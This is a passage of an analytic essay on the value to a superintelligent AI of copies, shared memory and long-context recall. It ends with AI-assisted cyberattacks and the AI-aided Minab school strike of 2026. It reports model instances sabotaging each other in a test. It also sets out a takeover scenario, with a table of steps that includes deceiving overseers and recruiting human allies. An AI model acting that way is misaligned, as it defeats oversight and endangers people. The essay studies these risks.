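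Shared weights don't guarantee shared goals either, because an instance's goals also depend on its instructions. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The instances assumed that the others were hostile, and they sabotaged each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of these conflicts ended in a truce, but most conflicts between instances of older models ended by force or not at all. A superintelligence that gave all its copies one stable goal might avoid such fights. It would still have to divide the work so that the copies covered every part of the goal, which the sepsis teams failed to do.

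Many of these weaknesses may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that most teams have relied on prompts, and predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead. Newer models show signs of progress. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents write a computer game, older models made conflicting changes, many of which were never combined. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and combined most of their work, although all the games were bad.

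### Sharing what one copy learns

Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronize their memories, so that each one knows everything any of them learned during the previous hour. They could do this by exchanging text, internal states or changes to their weights.

Text is the simplest method, and it works between different models. OpenAI used it during the Navier–Stokes effort, when a program collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and added them to new prompts. But text takes up space in the reader's context window. If 1,000 copies each write an hourly report of 1,000 tokens, the reports fill a context window of a million tokens. Reports from a billion copies would fill a million windows. The copies could combine these reports in three stages, with each summary covering 1,000 reports or summaries from the stage before. The final summary would then contain one token for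 every billion in the original reports, so it would leave out almost everything any one copy learned.

Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax". It occurs because an agent has to compress what it knows into messages. The copies could instead keep every report in a shared database, but then each would see only the reports it thought to look up.

Internal states carry much more detail than text. When a model reads a token, it stores the keys and values that its attention will use later. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each layer would store about 330 kilobytes per token. The token itself, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most 17 bits. A second instance with the same weights can load these numbers and continue as if it had read the text. AI companies already do this when many requests begin with the same document, which is one reason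 Google Cloud charges less for recently read tokens.

This method avoids rereading, but the loaded material still occupies the context window, where it can dilute attention and cause interference. It also loses connections between separate experiences. If one copy has read a staff list and another has read a delivery schedule, neither set of stored numbers reflects the other document. A copy that loads both must still work out that the driver and the night guard are the same person. The method normally requires identical weights, consistent with Bostrom's point that direct memory transfer needs a standard format. People can't read these numbers as they can read messages, so the copies would be harder to supervise.

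Changes to the weights take up no space in the context window. Developers already combine such changes when they train a large model. Many machines process different examples, calculate how each weight should change, and average the results. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, a full set of changes is 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry that in under three minutes, so hourly updates are physically possible.

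Averaging works best for lessons that many copies have in common. If one copy out of 1,000 learns the code to a door, averaging shrinks the change to its weights to a thousandth, probably too little for the others to learn the code. Adding the changes instead would preserve it, but would also make any change that all the copies share 1,000 times too large. Because many skills use the same weights, a change that teaches one thing can damage another. Sotala suggests putting skills into separate modules that copies could exchange, which might reduce the damage if skills can be separated.

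Replacing all the weights at once is easier than merging them. When OpenAI finished a better-trained version of its model partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, it switched the agents to that version. So every copy can gain a skill almost immediately, as Bostrom expects, but this doesn't mean that each copy knows everything the others have seen.

Hourly updates can also be too slow when a situation changes quickly. If one copy sees a guard leave at 10:05 and the next update is at 11:00, the others plan around a guard who is no longer there. More frequent updates would help but use more resources. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* applies the CAP theorem from computer science to this problem. When the connection between two groups of machines fails, each group must either stop answering or risk giving answers that disagree with the other's. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove that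 choice, although a good guess about what the other group is doing would reduce the harm.

### One mind or many?

According to AISafety.info, the line between a very well-coordinated group and one large system is blurry. A useful test is whether what one copy sees can affect any other copy's decisions in time and in enough detail to matter. Attention lets every token within a single instance draw on every earlier one, but separate instances can affect each other only through what they send.

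Anthropic tested how well groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17 to 36 percent. Human groups make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

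Opus 5's teams at the clinic failed patients partly because agents did not act on the facts they had. In 80 percent of the failed cases where the facts were scattered, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. In 57 percent, the agent that last acted for the patient had them all and still didn't book the appointment in time.

Dividing up the scene also makes connections harder to notice. If 250 instances shared the million cameras described earlier, and each watched 4,000 chosen at random, the same instance would see both of two related events only 0.4 percent of the time. Giving each instance one neighborhood would help with tracking a burglar down a street, but not with linking two accomplices on opposite sides of a city. To link them, the instances watching them would each have to report something that looked harmless on its own.

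Present systems are therefore better described as many minds that each see a part. Such a group can find one known face as well as a single mind that saw everything, because any copy that sees the face can report it. Predicting a plot from scattered clues is much harder, because no copy can know in advance which details the others need. A designer could put more of the scene into one larger instance, but that instance would then face the interference that separate copies were meant to avoid.

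## Would it remember everything?

Instances of an AI system that miss a connection today could still make it next week if they kept a record of what each of them saw. Complete recall would therefore make up for some of the weaknesses of divided attention. But a record is only useful if the system can find the relevant part and use it correctly. Suppose a caretaker mentions in March that the side door doesn't lock properly in wet weather, and in October an AI system wants to get a robot into the building. The system must have stored the remark, find it among everything else people said that year, and check whether it is raining. Machines already store information far better than people do. They are less reliable at finding and using it, although they improved a great deal in 2026.

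### Where a model keeps information

Present systems keep information in their weights, in the context window and in external files.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured the capacity of the weights by training small language models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and doubling the precision of each weight barely raised that figure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about half as much after 100. Weights are therefore poorly suited to storing something a model encounters only once.

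At 3.6 bits each, a trillion weights could hold

10¹² × 3.6 = 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes.

That is about eight days of compressed video from one camera. It is also much less than the text large models train on. Twenty trillion tokens, at four characters per token and Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, contain 80 trillion bits, over 20 times what the weights could hold. A model may be able to recite a famous speech that appeared thousands of times in its training text, but it will have lost the wording of most of the rest.

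The context window keeps every token of a text exactly. Pictures lose detail, because 250 tokens don't hold enough information to rebuild the two million pixels of a video frame. External files keep exactly what a program writes to them, but they don't affect the model's answers until something loads them into the window.

| Place | What it keeps exactly | How much it holds | How the model gets at it |
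|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mainly passages that training repeated many times | About 450 gigabytes in a trillion weights | Automatically |
| Context window | Text, but not the full detail of images | A million tokens in many current models | Through attention |
| External files | Everything | As much as the owner pays for | By searching and loading |

### An hour of one camera

At 250 tokens per frame and one frame per second, a context window of a million tokens holds

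1,000,000 / 250 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes,

of video from a single camera. A full day would fill almost 22 windows. By contrast, a one-terabyte disk, which costs very little, holds 18 days of compressed video from the same camera at its full frame rate.

The window is so much smaller because the system has to keep every token ready for use. The model in the previous section's example stored about 330 kilobytes of keys and values per token. At that rate, a full window would take up 330 gigabytes of fast memory, while the 67 minutes of video take up only 2.5 gigabytes on disk. Newer designs compress the keys and values, but anything much older than an hour still has to go into files.

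Searching those files can be expensive. If the cheap model in the earlier example had to reread a week of video from all million cameras to answer one new question, the bill would be

$62.50 per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ $38 million.

An index makes searching far cheaper, but it contains only what its designers thought worth recording. A list of every person and vehicle on film would not show which doors failed to lock. Rereading a week of footage from one camera would cost only $38, though, so a system that can narrow down roughly where to look can afford to check the footage again.

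### Which of the eight poems?

The best-known test of finding information in a long context window is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a very long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. In the version AI companies usually report, eight of the requests are identical, such as eight requests for a poem about tapirs, and each gets a different poem. The model must then reproduce one of them, such as the sixth poem, and a program scores how closely its answer matches the original.

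The older needle-in-a-haystack test is much easier than MRCR because it hides one odd sentence in text that doesn't resemble it. In MRCR, the model has to keep track of the order of nearly identical items, as a guard would have to do to describe a van's sixth visit. A model that chose one of the eight poems at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time and earn some partial credit for wrong choices.

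In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at a million tokens, compared with 18.5 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) listed much lower scores for two competitors. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* both reported scores above 95 percent.

| Model | Input length in tokens | Score | Reported by |
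|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 512,000 to 1 million | 55.5% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |
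| Muse Spark 1.3 | 512,000 to 1 million | 98.1% | Meta |

The scores are not perfectly comparable, since a range that starts at 512,000 tokens includes shorter, easier inputs than a test at a full million. Meta doesn't specify how many similar passages its test used, but it reports the same 73.8 percent score for GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI does for the eight-passage version, so the tests are probably the same. Some of Muse Spark's 43-point gain from one version to the next might come from training on similar tasks.

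The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long inputs. That seems right for the kind of finding MRCR tests, where the question specifies exactly what to look for and only seven other passages match the description. But a system that watches a building for a year would have to distinguish between thousands of similar events, often without a question specifying what to look for.

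### Is length the problem, or similarity?

Researchers at Chroma, a company that sells search tools for AI, popularized the term "context rot" for the way models get worse as their inputs grow. *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, all now old, and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks. The decline was worse when the input included text that resembled the answer but didn't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the researchers added a sentence about advice from a college professor. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

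Longer inputs usually contain more similar material, which makes it hard to tell whether the length or the similarity impairs recall. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested the two separately. Each test input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Liu surrounded the sentence with either neutral text, such as random words, or the same amount of text made of similar sentences giving codes for various things.

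With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, was right at least 96 percent of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. With similar sentences, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the shorter inputs, where Liu could test them separately, sentences about other things, such as the code of a mountain, lowered accuracy only a little. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Across five small models, accuracy on these shorter inputs was at least 97 percent without such a sentence and between 25 and 52 percent with one or more.

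The fall looks less alarming because nothing in the test, as Liu describes it, marks one of the river's codes as the true one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. A guess would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three, which is close to how the models scored. Liu's results are strong evidence that neutral text does little harm to this kind of recall, but they don't show how well models choose between old and new information when they have grounds for choosing.

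*Unable to Forget*, the 2025 study of interference discussed earlier, tests that choice directly. The models read a stream of updates, such as a patient's successive blood pressure readings, and had to report the latest value of each item. Every question had a clear right answer, and the latest values came just before the question. Yet accuracy fell toward zero as outdated values accumulated, and most of the wrong answers were old values. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and people show it when they give an old phone number instead of their new one. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only a little.

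Accuracy in that study fell with the logarithm of the number of outdated values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. A system that wrote down a guard's position every second would accumulate 3,600 positions in an hour, or almost 12 doublings. If each doubling lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, it would fall by 59 points. The newest models would presumably do much better than those of 2025, given their MRCR scores. An ordinary program could also avoid the problem by showing the model only the latest position and moving the rest to a file.

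Long inputs can also lead models to remember things that never happened. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models about people, objects and details that did not appear in a set of documents, so any specific answer was invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.2 percent of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could read that much invented answers to more than 10 percent. Some models that were good at finding real facts were still prone to inventing others. A system planning around a guard's habits could make worse plans if it confidently misremembered those habits than if it had no memory of them.

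### Finding one document among ten thousand

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, gave models up to 10,000 short documents, about a million tokens in total, and asked which one answered a question. To make this hard, they collected 24 documents per question that looked relevant but were not the right one. They trained a small model, called BlockSearch, and compared it with a conventional search system built from the same base model. The conventional system converts each document and question into a list of numbers, then picks the document whose numbers best match the question's.

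These are the shares of questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches, for which each system put the right document first:

| Documents | BlockSearch | MSA-4B, a larger model | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.2% |

BlockSearch failed mostly because of the attention dilution described earlier. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91 to 1 percent as documents were added. Some attention heads still found the right document even when the model named a wrong one. Gollapudi and colleagues then increased the differences between attention scores as the collection grew, and restricted some layers to the most promising documents. These changes raised the success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2 to 20 percent, about level with conventional search.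 On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the improved model found the right document 78.5 percent of the time, so part of the difficulty lies in the MS MARCO questions.

MSA-4B is designed for much larger memories. It stores compressed keys and values for each document, selects the few documents that best match the question, and attends only to those. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell by less than 9 percent as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. At 250 tokens per frame, 100 million tokens would cover four and a half days of video from one camera.

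This result is hard to reconcile with the fall from 93.8 to 16 percent that Gollapudi and colleagues measured with only a million tokens, since both groups used questions from MS MARCO. The most likely reason for the difference is that Gollapudi and colleagues filled the memory with items similar to the correct one. A model may be able to search a huge memory when most of it is irrelevant and still fail in a much smaller one full of similar items. Surveillance footage consists mostly of similar items, because the same people walk through the same doors every day.

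### Why new lessons can erase old ones

Information in the weights avoids these problems because it takes up no space in the window. People also store lasting skills by changing the connections in their brains. But if developers simply continue to train a network on new material, it can lose what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

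A tiny network can show how learning something new can damage what was learned before. Suppose a network rates how suspicious a vehicle is by adding up one weight for each of its features. The weights are 0.5 for "van", 0.5 for "white" and 0 for "red", so a white van correctly scores 1. The network now has to learn that red vans are harmless and should score 0. A red van currently scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, so training lowers the "van" and "red" weights equally until the score is 0, which leaves "van" at 0.25 and "red" at −0.25. This also lowers the white van's score to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, even though the new training involved only red vans.

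The network could have learned both lessons, since weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 would give both vans the right score. Training that alternated between the two would arrive at a solution like this. The forgetting happened because the network was trained on only one of them. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training, but for a large model this means repeating a lot of old material to teach a few new facts.

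Another approach is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested how well it still answered older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, but by 11 percent when they gave the model a large set of memory slots and changed only the slots most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways. This suggests that severe forgetting isn't inevitable, but one experiment with a fairly small model can't show that the method would keep working through years of daily updates.

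Some designs change part of their weights while they read. Chen and colleagues conclude that one of these, Titans, still suffers from catastrophic forgetting and recalls details less precisely than designs that keep the original keys and values. They offer MSA as the alternative, so they have an interest in the comparison.

In late 2026, the leading companies' products still rely mainly on notes and summaries for long-term memory. When a conversation becomes too long, Anthropic's software can replace the older part with a summary, a method called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. It therefore added an experimental feature to its programming tool, Codex, that lets GPT-6 Astra take notes as it works and search its earlier context windows for anything missing from the notes.

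Managing memory this way can make a large difference. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the default setup, and 99.9 percent with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning and compacted it when necessary. Models are also getting better at using their own notes. When Anthropic let two models keep files while they played the card game Slay the Spire, the files improved Claude Fable 5's results three times as much as they improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's.

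Notes work better for facts than for skills. A doctor can learn a patient's history by reading the file before each visit, but nobody learns surgery by rereading notes. An AI system that practiced something difficult for a month could write down what it had learned, but some of its skill might be hard to put into words. It would have to rely on its notes until its developers trained a new version. Developers now release new versions every few months, so the wait would be short compared with a human career but would still outlast most emergencies.

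### Is it better to forget?

Forgetting may be useful. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017) that memory exists to support good decisions, and that perfect records can make decisions worse. Forgetting details helps people generalize, because the details of one event rarely recur. Forgetting also keeps outdated information from competing with current information.

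Morris and colleagues' results fit the point about generalizing. Their models memorized training examples until their capacity was full. Given more data than they could store, the models memorized less of each example and began to learn patterns that also applied to new ones. The case of Solomon Shereshevsky also fits. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for decades and found that he could recall long lists of words years after hearing them. But Shereshevsky had trouble recognizing faces, because he noticed how much they changed with every expression, and he found abstract ideas difficult. He was one unusual person, so his memory may not have caused these problems.

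The cost of outdated information is easier to calculate. Suppose a guard has arrived at 9:00 every day for 300 days and then switches permanently to 10:00. A system that predicts the arrival time by averaging all its records equally will be wrong by

60 × 300 / (300 + *n*) minutes

after *n* days of the new schedule. It needs 1,500 days to get within 10 minutes. A system that gradually forgets, by giving today's arrival a weight of 10 percent and its previous estimate 90 percent, is wrong by 60 × 0.9ⁿ minutes and gets within 10 minutes after 18 days.

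AI agents that search the web also benefit from forgetting. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that as failed attempts piled up in the context window, four open models increasingly gave up or gave uncertain answers, long before the window was full. Prompting two of the models to continue hardly helped. For GLM-4.7, the share of searches that ended this way on the hardest test fell only from 58.2 to 57.8 percent. Deleting old search results worked better. Qwen3.5's average accuracy on three tests rose from 54.4 to 60.3 percent when the software removed all but the latest result each time the context reached a certain length. The model also made about two thirds more searches and page visits, so much of the gain probably came from searching longer. Having separate agents do parts of the search and report only summaries raised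 its accuracy further, to 64.9 percent.

A machine can have most of the benefits of forgetting and still keep the full record, which people can't do. Xia and colleagues deleted the results only from the model's window, and the agent could visit the same pages again. A system that kept all the guard's arrival times could notice that the pattern changed on day 301 and use only the later records. If the guard returned to the old schedule a year later, the system could use the earlier records again, while a system that had forgotten them would have to learn that schedule again.

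However, this works only if the system leaves unwanted information out of the window. *Unable to Forget* found that telling a model to ignore something it has already read is not very effective. So the system has to choose what to load before it knows what will matter, and the caretaker's remark about the door would have looked worthless for months. A person might remember the remark as soon as it started to rain, without deciding to search for anything. A machine could imitate this by automatically searching its files whenever it noticed something new. But a search for "rain" in a year of conversations would also return hundreds of remarks about umbrellas, traffic and canceled picnics, and the system would have to pick out the one about the door.

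## How much would these advantages matter in a conflict with people?

A system that remembered the caretaker's remark would know one way into the building, but getting into a building is a small part of winning a conflict. Some writers on AI risk think one or two large advantages over people could let an AI system defeat all of humanity. Others expect the physical world to slow such a system down, however much it can perceive, do or remember. Cyberattacks and the 2026 war with Iran allow a partial test of both views.

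### Why a few advantages might be enough

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough to win such a conflict. Groups of people have repeatedly dominated others through fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas, even though both sides had the same kind of brain. Such leads can grow because the stronger side uses its gains to get further ahead.

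The conquistadors' better weapons and planning might not have been enough on their own to defeat the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. But an AI system might find allies too.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, includes this in a scenario where the AI systems are no smarter than people. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human skills want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky estimates that its developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.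 (Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 was far lower, at 7 million workers.)

The advantages discussed so far would help with some steps of this scenario much more than others:

| Step | What it mainly needs | Where wide perception, parallel action or recall would help |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Skill and speed | Copies can try many strategies at once |
| Finding security flaws | Skill | Copies can check many systems at once |
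| Recruiting human allies | Skill at persuasion | Holding many conversations and remembering what it told each person |
| Pretending to do normal work on a company's servers | Consistency | Noticing and remembering everything the overseers might check |
| Developing weapons | Skill, laboratories and time | Copies can work on several designs at once |
| Building a protected headquarters | Land, machines and energy | Seeing an attack coming |
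| Disabling people's weapons | Access and timing | Acting in many places before anyone responds |

Wide attention and recall matter most when a system is deceiving its overseers, because the overseers choose what to check and one contradiction can expose the lie. These abilities matter less for making money or finding a flaw in a program, since neither task requires watching a million cameras. Parallel action matters most in the final attack.

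Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on there being many copies and on their coordinating well, but not on superhuman perception or memory. Coordination is the weaker assumption at present, since copies often work together badly even when they share a goal.

One objection is that people could switch the servers off. Karnofsky replies that human allies could rent servers for the AI systems, and that a fairly small hidden site could run an enormous number of copies. Another objection is that people would notice warning signs. He expects some, but compares the situation to a civil war, where people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. He describes the details as speculative, so they are best read as examples of how a takeover might work.

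### What more intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He still doesn't expect them to transform the world within days, because extra intelligence stops helping when something else runs short, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes.

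Amodei lists several things that might limit what a superintelligence could do. Cells take time to grow, and people take time to answer messages. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay hard to predict, as in the weather example. Laws and habits slow change, and nothing can travel faster than light.

A simple formula illustrates the idea. Let *I* be the amount of thinking that goes into a project and *P* its physical capacity, such as laboratories and factories, both measured relative to today. If the project needs both, its output might be

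2 / (1/*I* + 1/*P*).

When *I* and *P* are both 1, the output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.8 and a thousand times as much to 1.998, but no amount of thinking can bring it above 2. Doubling the physical capacity doubles that limit. An AI system in this position would gain much more from acquiring factories than from running more copies, which is why the headquarters matters so much in Karnofsky's scenario.

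The outcome would depend mainly on how quickly a system could turn thinking into physical capacity. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. Some advances have been delayed because nobody had thought of them. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often.

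The limits would also be weaker for a hostile system. Amodei's point about laws and habits explicitly assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that AI at this same level of ability raises concerns for civilization as a whole. He was estimating how fast a well-behaved system could help people, so his limits aren't evidence that a hostile one would be harmless.

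In a conflict, a system only needs to be faster than its opponents, who face the same physical limits. If officials take an hour to agree on a response, a system that thinks 100 times faster has the equivalent of about four days to plan its next move. This is a large advantage if the next move is sending a message or changing a computer program, but a small one if it is driving a truck across a country.

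Unpredictability would not remove the advantage either. Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, put warfare in the same category as poker, where the result of any one game is uncertain but the best moves reliably improve a player's chances.

### Defenders can use AI too

People would have AI systems of their own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations resist cyberattacks, has already used frontier AI to search government code. Its Project DROMOS found hundreds of potential flaws in a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

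The usual reply is that defenders have to cover every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems connected to the internet, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. Someone who checks *n* of them finds at least one flaw with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A person with time to check 20 systems has a 2 percent chance of success. A group of AI agents that checks all 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, even if each agent is no more skilled than the person. If the company uses the same AI first and repairs nine tenths of its flaws, the agents' chance falls to 9.5 percent. Using AI for defense therefore helps a lot but doesn't make the company safe. (The calculation treats flaws as independent. In practice, many systems run the same software, so one discovery can expose all of them and one repair can protect them all.)

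Once the attacker is inside, the same arithmetic helps the defender. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, an intruder who takes 1,000 actions has a 63 percent chance of setting off at least one. A takeover that required years of hiding would involve far more than 1,000 actions.

Defenders also have to keep their services running while they repair them. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes a series of outages in 2026, which affected banks and US air traffic control, to organizations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attacks.

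Karnofsky's more basic objection to relying on defensive AI is that the defenders' systems might join the attackers if AI systems shared goals that conflicted with ours. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with people, not on how evenly companies and governments had divided the systems among themselves. Whether the defenders' systems would switch sides depends on their goals, so evidence about their perception or memory can't settle the question.

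### Cyberattacks in 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using software designed for testing an organization's own defenses. The software directs AI agents that search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Compared with human attackers without such tools, the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

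None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools didn't let attackers do anything they couldn't normally do. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. Many attackers use older open models because those models' safeguards are easy to get around.

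These attacks are good evidence that speed and persistence can do harm without any new ideas. Many organizations had been relying on attackers not having time to look everywhere. The NCSC notes that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Familiar weaknesses were already the main problem before the autumn. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of a valid account.

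The attackers were also limited by how much work their people could handle. According to a Reuters report cited by TechRadar, one US company contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, and they replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. AI had multiplied the break-ins, but people still handled the payments, much as Waymo's cars had to wait for remote staff during the power cut. An AI system that ran the whole operation wouldn't have to wait for people.

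The NCSC also found that the agents' activity was easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. This finding is probably biased, because the agency can count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

The record may also go out of date quickly. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organization. The November findings describe attackers with cheap models, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

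### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir, to choose targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which ranked targets by importance. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

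With Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the software reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. A human staff would struggle to take in this much information and do this much work in parallel.

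It did not win the war. By July, the US commander reportedly told Washington that the military had mostly run out of designated targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. In terms of Amodei's argument, the US had plenty of planning capacity but too few targets whose destruction would end the war.

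Wide perception has limits on the battlefield too. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some other counts are higher.

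The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, a wall separated the two. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images and did not update its entry. As with the caretaker's remark about the door, the information was stored where the people who needed it could not get it.

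There were other warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that, for the sake of "expediency", the military had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence.

Press accounts disagree about how much AI is to blame. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Pentagon investigators found that excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed, along with the outdated intelligence and images. Staff had apparently expected Maven to spot outdated information. Palantir denies responsibility, saying that it was not its job to supply accurate data or spot gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI.

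In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, and it had still not published them in late November. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also unclear whether the military carried out an optional check on the intelligence behind the target. We therefore can't say how much of the mistake came from the software, the database or the hurry.

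The hurry was avoidable, even with AI. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of one analyst's time would take 1,000 hours, or 42 analysts working around the clock for a day. A large military can spare that many. But an analyst who saw only the old images would have had little reason to object, so the extra hour would have helped only if the analyst had used it to check other sources, such as the school's website or its active social media accounts.

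Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. An AI system that copies the existing process can make the same mistakes faster. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, a military that strikes 10 targets a day makes about one mistake every ten days and may learn from it before the next, while one that strikes 1,000 a day makes about ten mistakes on the first day.

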